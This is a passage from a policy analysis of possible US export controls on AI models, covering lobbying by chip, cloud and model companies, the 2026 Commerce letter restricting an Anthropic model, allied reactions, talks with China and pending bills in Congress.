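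Later complaints were similar. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for "the AI they want and need", according to ABC News. His wording could include models, but Nvidia, AMD and the European Commission objected to limits on chips. The two companies argued that these limits would push countries toward Chinese suppliers, and the Commission wanted EU members to be able to buy advanced chips without limits.

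The objections to the weights control came mainly from think tanks. In a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Cato Institute argued that the spread of American models is itself a resource, because developers can collect usage data worldwide only if people worldwide use their models. This is a good argument against restricting hosted access, which the rule did not do, but a weaker one against restricting copies of the weights. In Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, Cato's Matthew Mittelsteadt noted that every existing model was below the rule's threshold and objected that extensive training does not in itself make a model risky. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, criticized the limits on roughly 150 countries for a different reason, that they would reduce demand for American chips.

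Anthropic, by contrast, "strongly supports" the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and asks the administration to keep and strengthen it. Its argument is also mainly about chips. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American laboratories were increasing their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese ones threefold, and it warns that a delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the comment, mentions that the rule also covered model weights, but its recommendations focus mainly on the lead in computing power.

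The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 comments, which is few for a rule that affected every country.

The change of president did more than lobbying to end the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published the rule a week before Biden left office, over objections from some of the richest companies in the world. Trump's officials heard the same objections and were already hostile to Biden's AI policy. Still, they left the rule alone for almost four months, and Reason complained that Trump was letting it take effect. Commerce abandoned it two days before the compliance date, the same week Trump was visiting Middle Eastern countries whose chip purchases it would have limited. Companies and foreign buyers probably influenced the timing, and may have persuaded officials to drop the rule instead of amending it. Anthropic's comment, sent two weeks before Commerce's decision, had no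 visible effect.

### What chip lobbying has stopped since

In March 2026, BIS withdrew a draft rule for worldwide chip licensing. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft's tiers, which were based on the number of chips. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. An organization deploying 200,000 or more in one country would have needed government-to-government assurances and had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

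In November 2026, in a year of record lobbying by Nvidia, the government published a rule aimed mainly at data centers that serve Chinese companies. A worldwide draft had failed eight months earlier. WilmerHale notes that BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

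An important exception to this pattern is that Nvidia has also won fights over China. In April 2025 BIS told the company by private letter that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip there, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed course in July, again without a public document, according to National Law Review. In January 2026 BIS also eased its policy on the more powerful H200. Nvidia had a large Chinese business to recover, and it could offer the administration sales and tax revenue in return for a license. No leading American developer of closed models has a comparable business in China, so none would gain as much from reversing a control on sending models there.

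### Closed-model developers

Anthropic supports binding regulation of frontier models, but not through export licenses. In its statement on the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the letter met none of these conditions and that applying the letter's standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

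As an alternative, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and repeat offenders would pay rising penalties tied to their worldwide revenue. In his own essay of the same name, Amodei compares this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. He would limit it to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with protections against political favoritism. Officials could use such a law to keep a model from everyone, including Americans. The export controls he wants are on chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks democracies should share freely among themselves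 and deny to adversaries.

OpenAI objects to the government deciding who gets a new model, at least as a permanent arrangement. OpenAI wrote that the staged release of GPT-5.6 should not become the "long-term default" because this process keeps the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios. At the June G7 summit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, described talks about a global forum for AI standards.

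Google's position is less clear. In July 2026 it joined a public campaign against restrictions on open-weight models, and in September it signed the White House's voluntary accord. Neither step commits it to a view on licenses for closed models.

All three companies would lose foreign customers under a worldwide control on hosted access, but a control limited to China would affect them less evenly. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that in September 2025 Anthropic had become the only frontier developer to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as well as to users in China. Anthropic has a commercial reason to accept a rule based on ownership, because it would make competitors run the checks Anthropic already runs.

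### Open-weight developers and their investors

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter in which 25 companies and organizations asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the French developer Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the list grew to 77 within days. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined after first abstaining. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

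The campaign was partly about keeping foreign models available in the United States. Officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and two days before Huang's post nearly 200 startups had written to Trump opposing a ban, which they argued would raise their costs and entrench a few large American suppliers. Many signatories of the larger letter also had money at stake. Meta and Mistral publish weights, Nvidia sells the hardware that people run them on, and venture firms fund startups that cannot afford the best closed models.

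Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one and that a ban would not address his main security concerns. But he disputed the signatories' claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

These groups have done well so far. Both the January 2025 rule and the secret review framework of 2026 excluded published weights, and officials had not acted on the threatened ban when the letter appeared. How much of this the companies achieved is unclear, since the 2025 exclusion also followed from an older exemption for published technology. If BIS kept that exclusion, open-weight developers would have little reason to fight a control on closed weights, which might even bring them some foreign customers.

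### Cloud companies and Nvidia

Cloud companies are exposed to model controls because they sell other companies' models as well as computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, and that by Reuters' analysis they kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. A license requirement for foreign users would cost them part of that income and force them to screen customers. A worldwide control on weights could also affect where they run models, because to serve Claude from a data center in Frankfurt, for example, Amazon would need a copy of the weights there.

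Amazon nevertheless helped set off the June letter. Its researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the company took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it, distributes its models, and competes with it in AI. No public record shows that Amazon asked for an export control, but its role shows that a company can trigger a restriction that also hurts its own sales.

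A control on American model weights would not directly hurt Nvidia. The company would object if BIS restored the 2025 provision that extended the control to foreign models trained on American chips, because a customer in Paris or Seoul would then need US permission to sell some of the models it trained on them. Any rival whose chips came without this condition would have an advantage in selling to those customers.

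### How much the companies spend on lobbying

In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $17.89 million, Alphabet (Google's parent) $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The nonprofit Issue One counted $71 million for eight large technology firms (Particle.news, *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*). Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

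The companies that model controls would affect most directly spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing fast. The table combines half-year totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) with third-quarter filings from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Company | 2025 | July to September 2026 | January to September 2026 |
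|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | Under $3.53 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

Anthropic's 2025 figure is an upper limit, because Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Nvidia's nine-month total comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that seems to count more generously, since it puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million. Nvidia also uses a different accounting method from the other two companies, so small differences between the three mean little.

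The lobbying filings list subjects but not the amount spent on each. Anthropic's have included export controls since at least the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A year later the company lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, as UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports. Amodei supports that bill as a way to tighten chip controls, and Nvidia lobbies on export controls too. On chip exports at least, some of the money supports regulation, although Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, as complaining that all of it is on the side of no regulation.

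### Whether companies would prefer a rule to more letters

There is some evidence that companies prefer a published rule to a private letter, which can arrive on a Friday evening and shut down a product that night. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a clearer process within weeks of their run-ins with Commerce. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum on what its letter meant for investors: "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." A rule with a few months' notice would have given Anthropic time to separate foreign users from American ones and keep serving the Americans.

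But a predictable rule can hurt a developer more than unpredictable letters. If one major release in four draws a letter that blocks foreign sales for 18 days, the average delay is 4.5 days per release. If a rule instead required a license for every release, and BIS took 30 days to grant each one, the average would be 30 days. At that frequency, each letter would have to block sales for about four months to cause the same average delay. This comparison slightly understates the harm from letters, because withdrawing a product that customers already depend on hurts more than releasing it late. Even so, a developer would prefer a worldwide license requirement only if it expected many letters or very long ones.

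Even if BIS published a rule requiring licenses, it could still send a company a letter about a model below the rule's threshold. Companies can also negotiate their way out of a letter more easily than a rule, as Nvidia did with the H20 and Anthropic with Fable 5. One technology industry source told Axios in June that using export controls to enforce technology policy sets precedents for future licensing of releases, which suggests the source does not want more such controls.

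The developers want a domestic testing law or an agreed review process. They might accept an export rule as part of that bargain, particularly a narrow one that protected them from penalties when customers deceived them. The June letter has made them more willing to be regulated, but they still do not advocate export licensing.

### Foreign customers and the program to win more of them

Anthropic earned nearly two-thirds of its 2025 revenue in the United States, Reuters reports from a confidential draft of its prospectus. Total revenue was almost $4.6 billion, so customers abroad paid more than $1.5 billion. The public filing of October 2026 reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*). If the foreign share has stayed the same, Anthropic earned over $5.4 billion abroad in those six months.

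Usage is more international than revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. But consumers bring in much less revenue than businesses do, and subscriptions made up only $789 million of the 2025 total. Some business contracts also span many countries. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, plans to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and a worldwide control could interrupt the rollout in all of them.

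Anthropic lobbies for export controls on chips, but in the October filing it warned investors that future controls could limit where it and its partners build data centers and constrain its expansion abroad.

Meanwhile, the US government is trying to increase these sales. Trump created the American AI Exports program by executive order in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of hardware, tools and models. According to Axios, selected companies get faster export license reviews, priority for federal credit and help from American diplomats. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to cut off all foreign use of the best American models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the program's strategy.

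Ball's criticism applies to a worldwide cutoff. A license requirement for China would not conflict with the program, because the program's customers are allies and partners. Officials could make a broader rule compatible with the program by licensing approved packages quickly, as they already promise to do for hardware, but buyers would still know that Washington could refuse their next license.

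### Allied governments and the search for alternatives

French President Emmanuel Macron raised this problem over lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the shutdown. He argued that Washington's power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies and the economies that build on their models. Amodei urged the leaders to cooperate internationally rather than act unilaterally, DW reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, led talks on the sidelines about expanding access to advanced models.

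Commerce lifted the restriction about two weeks later, but there is no good evidence that Macron was the reason. Lutnick cited a new assessment of the risk, and Anthropic had made promises about security. Allies did not regain full access immediately. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic announced that it could release Mythos 5 to US organizations, but access for its international partners still had to be coordinated with the government.

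Governments that want to depend less on American models have few alternatives. National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that Mistral is the only developer outside those two countries that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. Several national projects are built on foreign models, including the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and a recent version of Singapore's SEA-LION, which use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. European, Gulf and Asian plans for their own data centers still rely on Nvidia's hardware.

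The easiest alternative is therefore Chinese. By mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. The shift toward them had begun about eighteen months earlier, so the June letter did not cause it, and OpenRouter's users are not typical of governments or large companies. But the letter gave customers a new reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, since the US government cannot switch it off. American developers can argue that any worldwide control would push customers toward Chinese models, which appeals to an administration that wants other countries to use American technology.

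### Who could stop which rule

The table gives a judgment on how each group would react to three possible controls, assuming that BIS continued to exclude published weights.

| Group | Sending closed weights to China | Hosted access for Chinese companies | Worldwide license for weights or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would accept | Would probably accept | Would resist |
| OpenAI and Google | Would accept | Would accept with protection from liability | Would resist |
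| Open-weight developers and investors | Mostly indifferent | Mostly indifferent | Would resist as a precedent |
| Cloud companies | Would accept | Would resist heavy screening duties | Would resist strongly |
| Nvidia | Indifferent, unless the rule covers foreign models trained on its chips | Mostly indifferent | Would resist |
| Allied governments | Would accept, unless it binds their own developers | Mostly indifferent | Would resist strongly |

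Nearly everyone would oppose a worldwide license, including the company most friendly to export controls. Together, they could probably stop a rule while officials are still drafting it and weighing its costs. They have less power in an emergency because Commerce can act before anyone has time to object, as the June letter showed.

None of these groups has a strong enough reason to stop a narrow control on closed weights. Nvidia and France might object if BIS extended it to foreign developers such as Mistral, but BIS could exempt those developers and lose little. The greater obstacle is that no company is asking for such a rule. Developers already refuse to send their weights to China, so a ban would add some paperwork without bringing them new customers.

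A rule against distillation would have supporters. Amodei wants the government to deter it, and Anthropic's policy head, Sarah Heck, has called it "IP theft and industrial espionage". Even the signatories of the open-weights letter accept targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, PPC Land reports, though they oppose sweeping limits on the technique. But to stop distillation, BIS would have to control hosted access, where its legal authority is weakest. Bessent has talked about using sanctions and trade blacklists instead. No company has much reason to lobby for the control that BIS could most easily defend in court.

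## What Congress and the White House are likely to do

No company is asking for export licenses on AI models, so the pressure for a formal control would have to come from politicians. President Trump can order a rule or veto a bill until 20 January 2029, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. Both have become more willing to restrict AI in recent months. But they are mostly discussing limits on selling chips to China or on releasing dangerous models to anyone, including Americans, and neither would be an export control on models.

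### What Trump objects to

Trump has resisted even voluntary review of new models. On 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an early version of the June executive order because he thought it "could've been a blocker" (Gold and Holmes, *White House postpones executive order on AI*, 2026). *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, then secured a shorter review period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. When Trump did sign, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models and called such oversight "government overreach" (CBN, *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*).

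Trump held to this view in September, when several AI executives were asking for a slowdown. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On the day he announced the voluntary accord with AI companies, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

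These objections are to slowing American developers down, which a ban on sending weights to China would not do. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that a country in the lead should not "open it up" to its rival and he was not looking to do so (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A narrow control would fit that remark. A worldwide license requirement would be much harder to reconcile with his other statements, although he let his commerce secretary impose one for 18 days in June.

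By November Trump was less dismissive of the risks of AI. He told reporters on 20 November that it "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) describes this as a new move for him. His party had just lost the midterm elections, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

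At the same briefing he said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. If he meant this literally, fewer model weights would leave the country, and a license requirement for them would cover fewer exports. The ban would also undercut his own program for exporting American AI, so officials may well soften it.

### The split between Commerce and Treasury

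Trump's cabinet disagrees about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling American chips there, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a harder line. The dispute became public in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Commerce, attributed its new chip rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. The 132-page rule still went out under the name of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau. Bessent had also complained that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative spent months urging Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of diverting Nvidia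 chips to China. Commerce blacklisted the company on 23 November.

Trump declined to choose between his secretaries' views. He described one as "you don't want to insult China" and the other as "down and dirty", and said he could not call either wrong (Horsley, 2026, *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*).

Lutnick and Bessent do not divide over models the way they do over chips. Lutnick is friendlier to exports than Bessent, but he signed the only export restriction the government has ever enforced on a model. Bessent led the push for some kind of safeguard against models that could help criminals attack banks, and Sacks opposed him (TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order*). Bessent is therefore the most likely sponsor of a rule on models, and Lutnick has no obvious principled reason to block one.

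Kessler is more reluctant. At the July hearing where he doubted that more regulation means more security, he invited Congress to judge him on enforcement instead (Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI*, 2026). BIS wants 370 new enforcement agents and, S&P Global reports, asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Yet Kessler said at the same hearing that new measures on chips and AI were on the way (Reuters' *Regulatory action on chips, AI is coming, Commerce official says*). The chip rule came four months later, but no rule on models has followed.

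His reluctance matters less than it did in July, because Treasury and the National Security Council have since shown that they can get his bureau to issue a rule. But the same rule deleted the control list entry for model weights, which is a discouraging sign for controls on models. BIS had already planned the repeal, so the China hawks may have just let it through. Still, they controlled the drafting and did not replace the entry with a narrower one for China.

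### What a new control would cost in talks with Beijing

Since October 2025 the United States has treated some export controls as negotiable. China responded to BIS's rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms with sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and other products. On 30 October Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

Bishop (2025), in *Outcomes of Trump-Xi meeting; No deal yet for Nvidia chips; Gaokao*, believed Washington had conceded export controls in a trade negotiation with China for the first time. According to The Japan Times' *Trump-Xi truce buys time as both seek leverage in broader fight* (2025), China's rare-earth rules could "put a cap on new U.S. export controls". China has this leverage because it produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, an International Energy Agency figure cited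 in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

Trump and Xi extended the truce to 10 January 2027 around the time of their Washington summit in September 2026, and the United States kept its blacklist extension suspended as part of the arrangement, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). The summit also produced a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a Board of Trade that agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

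With so many meetings, there is nearly always one coming up that a new restriction might spoil. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Trump suggested Lutnick had delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Still, the talks did not stop the November chip rule. BIS released it just before Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the day he met Xi (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*), but the meeting went ahead.

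A ban on sending closed weights to China would probably provoke Beijing less than the chip rule did, since Chinese companies do not receive those weights now. For the same reason, it would be a poor use of Trump's goodwill with Xi, starting a new quarrel for very little gain. A control on hosted access that substantially hindered distillation would hurt Chinese developers more and give Beijing more reason to retaliate.

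If the truce with China broke down, the White House would have a reason to impose controls rather than avoid them. When China announced its rare-earth rules in October 2025, Trump threatened to control exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November, and he dropped the threat only when the two countries agreed to the truce. In another trade fight, barring Chinese companies from using American AI would be an obvious way to put pressure on China, and officials would care less about whether it improved security much.

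The talks also restrain Trump more than they restrain Congress. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump became less able to keep his promises to Beijing after the midterms. Congress can pass a control that Trump has told Xi he does not want, and Trump can blame Congress for it.

### The new majorities and the veto

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass any bill Democrats agree on in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes.

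Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member present, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If all Democrats voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the Senate's Republicans.

Overriding a veto would be difficult, but Congress has done it to Trump before. He vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, and both chambers overrode him within ten days. Republicans support chip controls strongly enough that another override is imaginable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one chip bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2 and another in March by 42 to 0. No committee vote has shown how many Republicans would support export controls on models.

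Divided committee jurisdiction is a further obstacle. House Foreign Affairs and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), are mainly responsible for export controls. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department's AI testers and has led the Senate's work on model safety. A bill to license exports of dangerous models would involve both export controls and model safety, and the committees that know export law have spent their time on chips.

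In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked BIS for abandoning the January 2025 AI rule without a replacement (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She warned that high-end chips might be reaching Beijing as a result, but did not mention that the rule had also covered model weights.

Her counterpart on Senate Commerce, Maria Cantwell, likewise accused Lutnick of failing to enforce existing controls (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). Both senators will have more power to demand documents and hold up nominees once their party has the majority, but so far they have used their power to press for tighter chip controls.

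Some Democrats want a new panel to consolidate Congress's work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a Senate select committee, and Senator Chris Van Hollen has proposed a joint committee with the House. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Without such a panel, a bill that combines model safety with export controls would have to get past several committee chairs, any of whom could slow it down.

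### The bills on models

The leading proposals would regulate how American developers build and release models. The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has gone furthest in the House, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

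With this power, Lutnick could do much of what he attempted in June. He could order a developer to stop serving a model, both in the US and abroad, without arguing that answering a foreigner's question is an export. He could perhaps restrict only foreign use. But an emergency order to one company would not be a formal export control, because it is not a license requirement.

Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who introduced the bill with Obernolte, published a revised outline on 19 November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the main changes. Developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous 36 months would have independent assessors on site, with access to internal models and staff. If a developer failed to fix a problem the assessors found, Commerce could, after notice and a hearing, order it to act. Obernolte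 had not agreed to the revisions, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

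Two other proposals go further in some respects. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The table also includes the SAFE AI Act, part of a broader plan by Senator Mark Warner.

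| Proposal | Export license for models | Power to block or stop a model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, by emergency order | Introduced June 2026, revised outline in November |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | None reported | Yes, with court review | In negotiation in September 2026, without a public text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes, after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
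| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | Yes, by a ban on release and a pause in development | Introduced September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | No | None reported; it would set up government-led testing | Proposed July 2026 |

The Remote Access Security Act comes closest to controlling exports of AI models, but it would only give BIS a power that the bureau might never use on models.

### Why chips have the momentum

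The chip bills are much closer to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of Senate Banking, agreed to put three of them into the final defense bill for fiscal 2027. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law.

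The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips. The MATCH Act would give allies a period to negotiate limits on chipmaking equipment for China, after which the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. None of the three bills would require a license to export an AI model.

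Nvidia's troubles helped the bills advance. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies the allegation. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. In between, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, released records showing that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

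The scandal came at a good moment for the bills' sponsors, who already had texts and committee votes. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans had agreed by September 2026 to include the chip measures in their version of the defense bill. But the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, had passed the Senate in October 2025 and was still left out of the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In January 2026, Sacks was still fighting Mast over AI OVERWATCH, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

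By November, defending Nvidia's sales to China in public had become awkward for Republicans. The White House had added language on overseas data centers to AI OVERWATCH, though it had not endorsed the bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Trump had also said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the ban did not require him to change his mind.

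Lawmakers seeking chip controls could point to a company, a data center in Malaysia and a loophole. They have had no comparable case for models, because no American developer is known to have sold its frontier weights to China. Many of their advisers also think chips matter more. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". In September, Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said Trump could act immediately to keep advanced AI "software and hardware", in Roll Call's paraphrase, from China, but the bills he was promoting covered chips and the machines that make them.

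The satellite controls of 1998 suggest how quickly this could change. After reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used that year's defense bill to move commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list, where they needed the same licenses as missiles. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026) cites the episode as a warning against the chip bills. Its author voted for the measure as a congressman and now regrets it, because foreign manufacturers began selling satellites free of American parts. The episode is also a precedent for controls on models, since a scandal about China and a well-timed defense bill were enough to put a whole commercial industry under license.

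### The calendar to January 2029

Defense bills offer the best chance of a statute, but they come late in the year. The final text for fiscal 2026 appeared on 7 December 2025 (Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation*, 2025). The House passed its fiscal 2027 version on 22 July 2026, but the Senate had failed to open debate the week before, and the bill then stalled until after the elections (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*; Roll Call). The table's dates after January 2027 assume that the next two bills follow the same pattern.

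| Date | Event | What it means for a control on models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Final defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Negotiators have settled on chip measures, so a late addition on models is unlikely |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress begins | Sponsors must reintroduce their bills |
| 10 January 2027 | US–China trade truce expires | Another extension favors restraint, a collapse favors new controls |
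| December 2027 | Final defense bill for fiscal 2028 | Best chance of a statute that takes effect by the end of 2028 |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | Trump's successor takes office after both forecast deadlines |
| December 2028 | Final defense bill for fiscal 2029 | Too late unless the control applies at once |

If Congress puts a model control into the fiscal 2028 defense bill, Trump signs it on 20 December 2027, and the law gives BIS 180 days to write the rule, the rule would be due on 17 June 2028. That would be after the end of 2027, but BIS could miss the deadline by about six months and still issue the rule in 2028. The same provision in the fiscal 2029 bill would not produce a rule until mid-2029, so supporters of a statute effectively have one defense bill left in which to pass it. A separate law could move sooner, but Trump would be more willing to veto it than a defense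 bill.

In principle, Trump could have the executive branch write a rule at any time. He may feel freer to annoy the industry after the 2028 election, when he no longer has to help a Republican candidate raise money from it, but only eight weeks will then remain before the deadline. If his officials waited until a week before he left office, as Biden's did with the weights rule, they would miss the deadline by about two weeks.

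The election campaign will probably raise the pressure for AI rules of some kind. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in one exit poll from November 2026 called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Presumably few of these voters were thinking about export licenses, and candidates who want their votes will talk about electricity bills, jobs and safety at home.

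### A domestic safety law instead

Congress may therefore end up regulating frontier models without controlling their export. If officials had the power to block unsafe releases, they could stop a dangerous model before anyone in the United States or abroad had it, and they would seldom need to consider whether foreigners could still use it. A law granting that power would also create a statutory process, which Anthropic and several of its critics called for after the June letter.

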